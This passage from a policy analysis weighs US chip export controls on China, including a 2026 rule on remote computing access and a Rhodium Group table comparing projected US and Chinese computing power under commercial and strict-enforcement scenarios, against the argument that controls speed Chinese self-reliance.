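Wessner (2026) takes a position between them in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they can't secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and combine them with sustained investment in American innovation. Lee could agree with most of this, since a policy may slow China for a few years and still leave it more self-reliant.

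Graylin reaches a similar judgement from his conversations in Shanghai. He thinks the controls hurt the most advanced labs, but that Chinese companies have now organised themselves around the shortage, so further tightening will achieve less. He describes the policy as "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". Lee does not seem to have replied directly to the evidence that the controls hurt Chinese labs.

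### What if the controls become stricter?

Chinese labs had been renting American chips in overseas data centres, which did not require importing them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a rule restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power. Kurland (2026) discussed the rule at CSIS in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. It also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of chips being passed on to China is high.

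Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference strict enforcement would make. The research firm compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its first scenario, Washington takes a more commercial approach and lets Chinese customers rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

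| US computing power as a multiple of China's | Commercial approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If Chinese production grew at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement would clearly leave the United States further ahead. Lee's thesis is a reason to doubt that growth would be the same, because Chinese companies have more cause to build and buy domestic chips when they can't get American ones. In the case most favourable to her argument, production grows fast under strict enforcement and slowly under the commercial approach, and the American advantage in 2030 is five to one under both policies.

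Even in that case, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in 2027. It also leads to lost sales and, after 2030, a Chinese chip industry that needs American technology much less. Computing power is also only a rough guide to innovation, the subject of Lee's article. Still, the figures suggest that the risk she describes would have to be very large to outweigh the immediate effect of the controls.

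How much the next few years matter depends partly on whether AI systems will soon be able to build their own successors without human help. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and other supporters of tight controls think this could quickly give the leading country a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, regarded it as another step in normal progress and warned, much as Lee had, that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. Lee doesn't share Huang's commercial interest in selling chips, but her argument, like his, is stronger if the competition is slow. She told Kuo that Beijing sees a "long game". If Anthropic is right about the speed of AI progress, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s may come too late to change the result.
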